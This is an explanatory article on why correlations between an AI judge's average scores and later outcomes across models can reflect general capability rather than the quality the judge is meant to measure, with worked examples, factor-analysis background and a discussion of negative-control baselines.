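# General capability as a confounder when AI judges are validated by correlations across models

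## How an AI judge is validated against later outcomes

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. It receives a request, one or two responses and instructions, and returns a rating (say, 4 out of 5 for soundness of reasoning) or a preference between the two responses. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and much of what language models write, such as medical advice and market forecasts, has no answer key. The judge's named quality is the property it is instructed to assess, such as honesty, helpfulness or soundness of reasoning.

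When nobody has correct labels for individual answers, researchers often test an AI judge by averaging its scores for each of several models and checking whether the models with higher averages also do better on some later or external result, called the outcome. A high correlation doesn't establish that the judge measures the intended quality, because stronger models tend to do better on almost everything, and a judge that responds to general capability could also pass this check.

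### When there are no correct labels

Ordinary validation compares the judge with human raters and needs no later outcome. Evaluators collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into one "gold label", and count how often the judge agrees with it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong when an item has more than one defensible rating. Suppose a rater finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a sarcastic comment, but the form allows only one answer. If such raters usually tick "not toxic" and the judge usually returns "toxic", the evaluator records a disagreement, even though the raters would have accepted either answer.

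*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) compared two ways of validating judges across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Validation on forced choices, where raters must pick a single option, selected judges that were up to 31% worse when used in a further task than those selected by letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In content filtering, an example from the paper's first version, performance is measured by how often the judge and the human raters make the same decision to allow or suppress an output.

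That remedy still depends on people who can rate the item today, and for some work nobody can. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) considers the written rationales that AI systems give for investments. The rationale is available at once, but the return that would support or refute it may take years to arrive, and even then a bad trade can make money through luck or a good one can lose it. Chang and colleagues argue that expert panels do not solve the problem, because the experts don't know the future return either and may be swayed by presentation.

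Some work is too long or too specialised for people to check in the quantities an evaluation needs, so evaluators tend to use more models instead. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately judges mark answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions, using gold labels from a majority vote of three stronger language models. Such labels are useful for comparing judges, but they are themselves judge output and would need validating too.

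### The design, step by step

A later outcome offers a way round the missing labels. The procedure is short:

1. Choose *n* models and a set of tasks.
2. Collect each model's output on every task.
3. Have the judge score every output for the named quality, and average the scores for each model.
4. Wait for the outcome, or measure it, and reduce it to one figure per model.
5. Correlate the *n* pairs of numbers.

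In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people use judges in practice and found that the work typically ends with correlating the judge's scores with some reference metric.

In an invented example, six models each forecast several hundred events and explain their forecasts. A judge rates how sound the reasoning in each explanation is before anyone knows the outcomes. Months later, after the events resolve, the evaluators compute each model's accuracy.

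| Model | Judge's average score for soundness (1 to 5) | Later forecast accuracy (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 52 |
| B | 3.0 | 58 |
| C | 3.3 | 57 |
| D | 3.6 | 66 |
| E | 3.9 | 69 |
| F | 4.2 | 74 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is 0.94 because B and C swap places between the two rankings. With only six points, chance could have affected the result, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about 0.77, which is still strong, to above 0.99.

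*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, has language models forecast events traded on prediction markets and grades the forecasts once the events resolve. The team also had an LLM judge rate the soundness of five models' reasoning on five dimensions. GPT-5 averaged 3.88, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.57, Grok 4 3.48, Claude Sonnet 4 3.41 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68, and the team linked these differences to the quality of the forecasts. Human raters scored 170 of the predictions with the same rubric, and their ratings differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. That is reassuring if the gap is the same for every model, but if it varies, half a point is enough to reorder the top four, whose averages lie within 0.47 of each other.

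The correlation in the invented table is a system-level correlation, meaning that each data point is one model's average. An item-level correlation uses single answers or single tasks as data points. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) distinguishes the two by their order of operations. The system-level method averages each model's scores over all tasks and then correlates the averages. The item-level method correlates the scores of different models' answers within each task and then averages those correlations over the tasks. Only the system-level correlation is possible when the outcome exists only per model, such as a year's trading profit, and cannot be divided among individual answers.

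An AI judge can agree weakly with people on individual comparisons but closely at the system level, where whole models are ranked. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges re-decided 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with the individual votes, with a Cohen's κ of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. Part of the weak agreement must come from the voters, since each comparison has only one user's vote. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, did poorly at both levels, with a κ of 0.05 and a rank correlation of 0.22.

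### Repeating a score and measuring a quality

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer the same score when run again, and valid if the score measures what it is meant to measure. A judge can be reliable and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, takes its definition of validity from measurement theory in the social sciences, where a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to a defined concept.

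Reliability is much easier to test than validity, since it takes only a second run, with no labels or outcomes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments and measured both repeatability and position bias for 16 of them. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and position bias was the distance between the first-placed response's win rate and one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the audit, 0.992, but a position bias of 0.192, which means its win rate was about 19 percentage points from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. All runs used temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, which favours high repeatability. The other 14 judges did not combine high repeatability and bias to this degree, so the audit shows that a repeatable judge can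 be biased but does not suggest that repeatable judges usually are.

Agreement among several judges is no better evidence that their scores are valid. The three judges in *ValueBlindBench* came from different companies and agreed well, with an average weighted κ of 0.72. Yet together they scored correct but very short investment rationales 2.81 points below ordinary ones on a five-level rubric. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond to quality by editing the texts they compare. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the quality in question intact, but 0.319 for changing their verdict when a minimal edit changed that quality.

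In the table of six models, averaging over several hundred explanations mostly cancels random error in the judge's scores, but a steady preference for long or fluent prose remains in every model's average.

### Two claims from one correlation

People use a correlation like the 0.97 above to support two claims that need different evidence. The prediction claim is that the score predicts the outcome among models like these. The measurement claim is that the score measures the named quality, here soundness of reasoning.

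The table bears directly on the prediction claim. A company that wants a forecasting model, and has a seventh candidate much like the other six, can reasonably use the judge's score without knowing why it works. But the claim covers only models "like these". *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about judges for search engines. Researchers test such judges on systems that were leading when someone assembled the test data, then cite the result as grounds for using the judge on future systems, which may work quite differently and on which nobody has tested it.

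Whether the judge's score measures soundness matters when someone uses it not just to forecast outcomes but to explain why one model does worse than another, to choose between two equally strong models, or to train a model to score higher. Yang and colleagues move toward the claim that it does when they attribute the weaker forecasts of the other four models to deficiencies in how those models synthesise evidence and fit their predictions to their reasoning. They may well be right, but GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout differ in many other ways, and five averages cannot separate the effect of the difference the judge's rubric describes from the effects of the others.

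A judge's scores can predict an outcome even when they measure very little. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case from search. The researchers took 256 human judgments of which documents were relevant and, in place of a judge, marked every remaining document as irrelevant without reading it. These labels agreed with the human labels worse than chance would (a coefficient of −0.34), yet the ranking of search systems they produced still correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from the full human labels. The 256 human judgments presumably account for a good part of that correlation.

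Less accurate verdicts can also be more useful. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on rewards from a judge and varied the form of its verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings agreed less with the gold labels in all four settings tested. The size of the effect is uncertain because several of the gains were small and one of the three models used to create the gold labels also graded the final results. Still, a judge's success in a later task is weak evidence that its individual verdicts are correct.

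### A third variable behind both columns

In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more years of lessons. Age is a common-cause confounder here, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without any other link between them. A head teacher could predict reading scores across the whole school fairly well from shoe sizes, so the prediction claim holds, but the measurement claim is plainly false. Within a single class, where the children are all about the same age, the prediction would mostly fail too.

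Model strength may be a confounder in the table, as age is in the school. Suppose A is a small model from two years ago, F is the largest and newest, and the others fall in between. F probably writes clearer and better-informed explanations than A, and a judge may reward these qualities whether or not the inferences are sound. F probably also forecasts better, since it knows more and handles probabilities better. Strength would then raise the figures in both columns, and the correlation could come out near 0.97 whether the judge was excellent or had never picked out an unsound argument. Adding twenty more models of similarly varied strength would narrow the confidence interval, but it would not help the evaluators determine which kind of judge they had.

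## The general capability factor across language models

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) usually do well on coding and general knowledge too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

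In 1904 Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to account for it. The counterpart for language models is the general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. It is a more exact version of the "strength" that may have driven both columns in the forecasting example.

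### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a variance of 1. The analyst then computes the correlation between every pair of columns and arranges the results in a square matrix.

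Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and dividing that eigenvalue by the number of benchmarks gives the component's share of the total variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

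If every pair of four benchmarks correlates at 0.7, the first component weights all four equally. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so it accounts for 3.1/4 = 77.5% of the variance. The other three components account for 7.5% each.

Factor analysis instead starts from an assumption about how the scores arise. With one factor, the assumption is

*z* = *λg* + *e*

where *z* is a model's standardised score on a benchmark, *g* is the model's position on the factor, and *λ* is the benchmark's loading, which is the correlation between its scores and the factor. The last term, *e*, holds everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. If these specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the example, loadings of √0.7, or about 0.84, reproduce every correlation exactly. The factor then accounts for 70% of each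 benchmark's variance, and the other 30% is specific to the benchmark.

PCA gives a higher figure, 77.5%, because a component is a sum of actual scores and so includes some of each benchmark's specific error. Some researchers also report the factor's share of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share), which is 100% in this example. Percentages from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

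Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis and PCA to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. For 13 of the models, they averaged the scores on all the factors and compared the averages with Chatbot Arena ratings. The average from factor analysis correlated with the ratings at 0.73, and the average from PCA at only 0.28. Averaging gives the minor components as much weight as the first, which may have hurt PCA more. A plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86, so a capability index (a measured stand-in for the general factor) can be very simple and still rank models much as people do.

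### What the analyses found

The first analyses pointed to several abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models, many of them variants of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad test suite. They extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The three factors together explained 82% of the variance and correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51.

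The solution fitted poorly by the usual measures, with about as many tasks as models. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, still produced much the same groups. The reasoning factor may depend heavily on two large versions of InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next model scored 1.04. Tests of truthfulness and social bias loaded on this factor as heavily as mathematics problems did. This is an early sign that a test's name is a poor guide to what separates models on it.

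In larger samples of models, a general dimension explained most of the variance in benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on eight benchmarks. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all eight, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had already found a general factor in a much larger sample. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, that sample had 591 models and the factor explained about 66% of the variance.

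The result holds for more recent models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

Most of these studies derive the factor structure from the data. In a confirmatory factor analysis, which Ilić and Gignac used, researchers instead specify possible structures in advance and test how well each fits. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They rejected both the structure in which each benchmark measures an independent ability and the one in which a single factor explains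 everything. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on the general factor and on a second factor specific to the benchmark.

The margin over the one-factor structure was small, with a score of 0.05 on the main measure of misfit against 0.06 for one factor and 0.09 for independent abilities. Flexible structures still fit well when the team assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmarks' names only partly describe what is left after the general factor. The 4,000 entries also represent far fewer than 4,000 independent models, because many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few originals.

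Hardy and colleagues also compared the official leaderboard ranking with a ranking by the general factor that adjusted for model size and submitter. The two rankings correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A leaderboard average therefore separates strong models from weak ones much better than it ranks the strongest models.

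### Epoch AI's second dimension

Epoch AI publishes a capability index that reduces each model to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

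Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and its prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses PCA to examine this leftover variation. The first component has positive weights on the benchmarks and captures about half of the variance. The second, much smaller component has positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude; the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The first component's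 share is well below the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report. This gap doesn't show that the factor has weakened, because Epoch AI used more varied benchmarks and had to fill in missing scores from similar models.

### Why studies count different numbers of factors

The number of factors depends partly on the rule used to choose them. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. The Hull method balances goodness of fit against the number of factors.

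*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied two of these rules to 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
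| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule | 1 |

The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are compatible with one dominant dimension. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would typically produce a largest eigenvalue of around 3, so keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 is lenient. The team also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads any general dimension across all eight. The factors are still stable in these data, since all eight reappeared when the team removed a random 30% of the models.

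Even when only one factor is retained, smaller ones may still carry some information. In Zhu's data the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, while the second was only 0.91 and failed both retention rules. Zhu still extracted three factors and used them to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the three factors explained 81% of the variance and a simple average explained 77%. The three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods but worse with tree-based ones, which predicted less well overall.

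The choice of models also affects the correlations. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations. Krakauer ran PCA separately on models from three release periods, using the same four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The decline is consistent with a move towards specialised reasoning models, but four models are too few to establish this.

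Krakauer also removes the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and takes the mostly negative correlations that remain as a sign of hidden specialisation. Their mean is −0.24, but subtracting a nearly even average from five standardised scores forces the mean correlation to about −0.25 for any set of models. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of narrower skills. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53.

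Finally, a factor can only reflect the tests in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three neuropsychological tests. The overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on the visual pattern puzzle version of one test correlated at only 0.09. A table with many such tests would probably yield more factors.

### A cause or only a summary

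When all the correlations in a table are positive, the first principal component always has positive weights on every test, so finding such a component doesn't explain where the correlations came from. Krakauer borrows a distinction from the debate about human intelligence, between *g* as a statistical regularity and *g* as a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on tests. The studies above establish the regularity for language models, but several different causes could produce it.

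Scale is one possible explanation for the general factor. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in a similar way, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training (R² above 0.9). Hardy and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was associated with an increase of 1.05 units in the general factor. The change was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six benchmark-specific factors, and 0.52 for the sixth, MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because model families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

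Newer data and training methods are another possible cause. In Zhu's sample, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Later models tend to have better data, better algorithms and more compute, so release date reflects all three. But much of the shared variation remained after Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size, and after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

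A third possibility is that abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness calls this the "contingent" world. It contrasts this with a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds.

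The answer depends mainly on how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since broad transfer would make much of it unnecessary, though developers might buy such data and still get broad transfer. A cleaner test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what developers have trained for, and benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample. The visual puzzles that barely tracked the benchmark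 average fit the contingent world better, but that result comes from only ten models, which is weak evidence.

### How overlapping skills imitate a single cause

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can also appear when no general ability exists. Suppose there are thousands of small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that the mathematics is easiest if each test draws on each skill independently with probability *p*.

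With *N* equally important skills, a test score is the sum of about *pN* of them, and its variance is proportional to *pN*. Two tests share about *p*²*N* skills, so their covariance is proportional to *p*²*N*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of *p*. If each test uses 70% of the skills, every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, as in the four-benchmark example. PCA would again give a first component with 77.5% of the variance, and a one-factor model would again fit perfectly with loadings of √0.7. No analysis of the correlations alone could distinguish this case from one with a single real cause.

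Language models plausibly have skills of this kind, such as following a long instruction, keeping track of quantities or noticing an error in an earlier step, and many benchmarks require several of them. Skills might also support one another during training, as when better reading makes it easier to learn from mathematics textbooks. This would also produce positive correlations without one common cause.

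### What each reading means for a "common cause"

If the general capability factor is a real cause of model performance, it affects both the judge's scores for the soundness of explanations and the later accuracy of the models' forecasts. It may also be a cause of sound reasoning itself. In that case, no developer could improve a model's reasoning without improving nearly everything else, and observing more models would never show sound reasoning varying separately from general capability.

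If scale, newer methods or broad spending by developers explains the factor, those are the common causes, and the factor is a useful summary of their effects. The correlation between judge score and outcome then depends on industry practice. A developer who spent money on better forecasting but neglected the quality of written explanations could produce a model that does not fit this correlation.

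Under Thomson's account, the judge's score and forecasting accuracy depend on many skills rather than a single common cause, and they correlate to the extent that they depend on the same skills. Standard benchmarks may barely test some of these skills, so two models with the same benchmark average could still differ in skills that raise both. "Common cause" is then shorthand for everything that influences both measures apart from the soundness of the reasoning, and a capability index captures only part of it.

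## How one common cause makes two scores correlate

A small linear model is enough to calculate how much correlation a shared influence produces between a judge's scores and a later outcome. In this model, capability is a single variable that can represent one ability or summarize many.

### The formula and its two paths

Each model has a capability *G* and a level *Q* of the named quality, which in the forecasting example is soundness of reasoning. The judge's average score *J* and the later forecast accuracy *Y* may depend on both:

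*J* = *aG* + *cQ* + noise

*Y* = *bG* + *dQ* + noise

*J*, *Y*, *G* and *Q* each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. *G* and *Q* are independent of each other, and the noise in each equation is independent of everything else. The weights are therefore correlations. For example, *a*, the judge's loading on capability, is the correlation between its scores and capability, and *c* is the correlation between its scores and soundness.

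With standardised variables, the correlation between *J* and *Y* is the average of their product. Multiplying the two equations gives *abG*² + *cdQ*², plus terms that each multiply two independent variables. Those terms average 0, while *G*² and *Q*² average 1, which leaves

*r*(*J*, *Y*) = *ab* + *cd*

As a diagram, the model has four arrows: capability and soundness each have one to the judge's score and one to the outcome. No arrow joins the score to the outcome, because a judge's opinion of an explanation doesn't change what happens in the world. The two are connected only through their shared causes. The path through capability contributes *ab* to the correlation and the path through soundness contributes *cd*, but an evaluator observes only the total.

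Even an excellent judge's correlation therefore comes from a common cause, and claiming that the judge measures soundness means claiming that soundness is that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out that when two events have two separate common causes, holding only one cause fixed leaves the events correlated. Holding capability fixed would leave any correlation due to soundness, but also any due to another cause nobody has thought of.

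### Two judges with the same correlation

Let *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.4, so that forecast accuracy depends heavily on capability and less on soundness. Judge A responds to capability alone, with *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0. Judge B responds to both equally, with *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.6. Their correlations with the outcome are

Judge A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.72

Judge B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72

Judge A's scores contain nothing of soundness, yet it passes the validation exactly as well as judge B.

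The two judges' correlations with the outcome differ among models of equal capability, where *G* is constant. Among these models, judge B's scores have a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and the outcome has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Their covariance is *cd* = 0.24, so their correlation is 0.24/√(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.5. For judge A, *cd* is 0, so the correlation is also 0. These are partial correlations, which are easy to compute here only because the example supplies the true value of *G*.

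If the variables follow normal distributions, the correlations convert into the chance that the judge's favourite of two models is also the better forecaster:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with soundness | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The same, with capability fixed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks the better of two random models | 76% | 76% |
| Picks the better of two equally strong models | 50% | 67% |

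Even if we knew *b* and *d* exactly, we could conclude from a correlation of 0.72 only that *c* is between −0.17 and 0.89. A judge with a *c* of −0.17 would slightly prefer unsound reasoning.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows a similar problem with judges that compare answers in pairs. The usual statistical model gives each answer a hidden quality and assumes that the better answer tends to win. To account for a judge's bias toward elaborate answers, researchers can add a bonus that grows with elaboration. But if they raise the bonus and lower the estimated quality of elaborate answers to match, the model predicts exactly the same verdicts. No number of comparisons can therefore separate quality from bias, and the researchers' prior assumption about the bonus determines how much they attribute to each.

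The least realistic assumption in the linear model is that capability and soundness are independent. If they correlate at *ρ*, the formula gains a third term, *ρ*(*ad* + *bc*). With *ρ* = 0.3 and the same weights, judge A's correlation with the outcome rises to 0.83. Its scores also correlate with soundness at 0.27, although they don't depend on soundness. Even a direct measure of soundness would therefore correlate somewhat with judge A's scores across models.

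### Why zero is the wrong comparison

The usual significance test checks whether the true correlation could be zero. If capability affects both the score and the outcome, *ab* is above zero regardless of soundness, so rejecting zero provides little information about *c*.

In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) complained that in his field "everything correlates to some extent with everything else". He and David Lykken had cross-tabulated the questionnaire answers of 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors on subjects such as their fathers' jobs, siblings, religion and whether they liked school. All 105 pairings of 15 variables showed statistically significant associations. Students without siblings, for example, were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Meehl stressed that these are real differences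 with tangled causes, so a larger sample only makes them easier to find.

To show how this affects a significance test, Meehl imagined researchers who draw a theory from one pot and two variables from another, then pretend that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. If the average correlation in the field is 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, a worthless theory passes about one time in three, rather than the one time in twenty expected from the significance level. This figure assumes that the researchers pick the direction at random, which halves a theory's chance of passing. Meehl thought this assumption was too generous to the test. Ability tests nearly all correlate positively, so anyone who knows the field would almost never guess the wrong direction.

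Language models are an extreme case of Meehl's problem. The direction of a correlation is just as easy to guess, and the typical correlation is more than twice as large. With 20 models and a true correlation of 0.7, a one-sided test gives a significant result about 97% of the time.

### An unrelated benchmark as the baseline

Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate figures for the background correlation in each area of psychology, but several exist for language models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks among chat models. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests that measure much the same thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64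 between the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 is similar.

None of these figures can serve as the baseline for a particular judge, because a correlation also depends on the outcome and on which models are in the sample. The evaluators should take a capability benchmark that does not measure the named quality and correlate its scores for the same models with the same outcome. In the linear model, a benchmark with a loading of 0.85 on capability has a correlation of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 with the outcome. A judge with a correlation of 0.72 is only 0.04 higher, and with 20 models the standard error of that difference is about 0.1.

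Epidemiologists call such a comparison a negative control. To find out whether smoking during pregnancy harms a child, they compare how strongly the mother's and the father's smoking are associated with the child's outcomes (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017, *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*). Both parents' smoking reflects the family's circumstances, but only the mother's exposes the child directly in the womb. A markedly stronger association for the mother is therefore evidence of an effect in the womb.

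According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), this kind of control must have no causal effect on the outcome and must share the confounders of the variable under study. Probability puzzles would be a poor control for a judge of forecasting explanations, because skill with probabilities helps a model forecast. The visual pattern puzzles that barely tracked models' benchmark averages would also be a poor control, because capability hardly affects scores on them.

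A single benchmark may be atypical, so it is safer to use many. Bots and colleagues describe a method that replaces the assumption of zero with the distribution of results from a large set of controls. Its first two applications used 37 and 67 controls. An evaluator could likewise correlate a few dozen benchmarks with the outcome and check whether the judge correlates with it more strongly than nearly all of them do.

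A judge can still beat the baseline merely because the benchmark measures capability poorly. Sanderson and colleagues simulated studies in which neither the exposure nor the control had any effect. When 10% of the control's values were wrong, a false gap of 0.046 appeared between the two estimated effects, and when half were wrong, the gap was 0.140. Similarly, a short or nearly solved benchmark measures capability with more noise, which lowers the baseline. A benchmark with a loading of 0.6 sets a baseline of only 0.48, which would make judge A look impressive.

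A judge that fails to beat the baseline may still respond to the quality. Half of what judge B responds to is soundness, yet a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 would match judge B's correlation of 0.72.

### When the confounding matters

The confounding does no harm when the judges are used to rank new models from the same population, because Judges A and B are right equally often. Meehl likewise exempted purely predictive uses from his criticism, such as using a sign in the Rorschach inkblot test to predict the risk of suicide. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy, which is enough for someone who only wants the accuracy ranking.

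Sometimes the judge is supposed to detect capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges' pairwise verdicts to predict the capability of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. It typically chose each judge from the strongest models of the previous half-year. The predictions' mean squared error on each task was lower than a baseline method's by a median of 1.09. Changing the judge made a median difference of only 0.30.

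A harmless judge may still add no useful information. In the linear model, capability alone has a correlation of 0.8 with forecast accuracy, higher than either judge's scores, and explains 64% of the variance. Adding judge B's scores raises this to 73%, but adding judge A's leaves it at 64%. A company that already has a good benchmark average would gain nothing by paying for judge A.

The confounding matters when a user has to choose between equally strong models, because judge A then does no better than a coin toss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a similar drop when the confounder was differences between prompts rather than capability. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within a prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every candidate,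 and agreement on those prompts raises the overall correlation without helping to identify the best answer to a given prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

Part of that failure came from the scoring format, since the judge gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs it needed to distinguish. In an easier test with two answers at a time, comparing the answers directly captured 61% of the possible improvement, while scoring them separately captured 21%. A weak correlation among similar candidates can therefore mean that the scale is too coarse to show differences that the judge detects.

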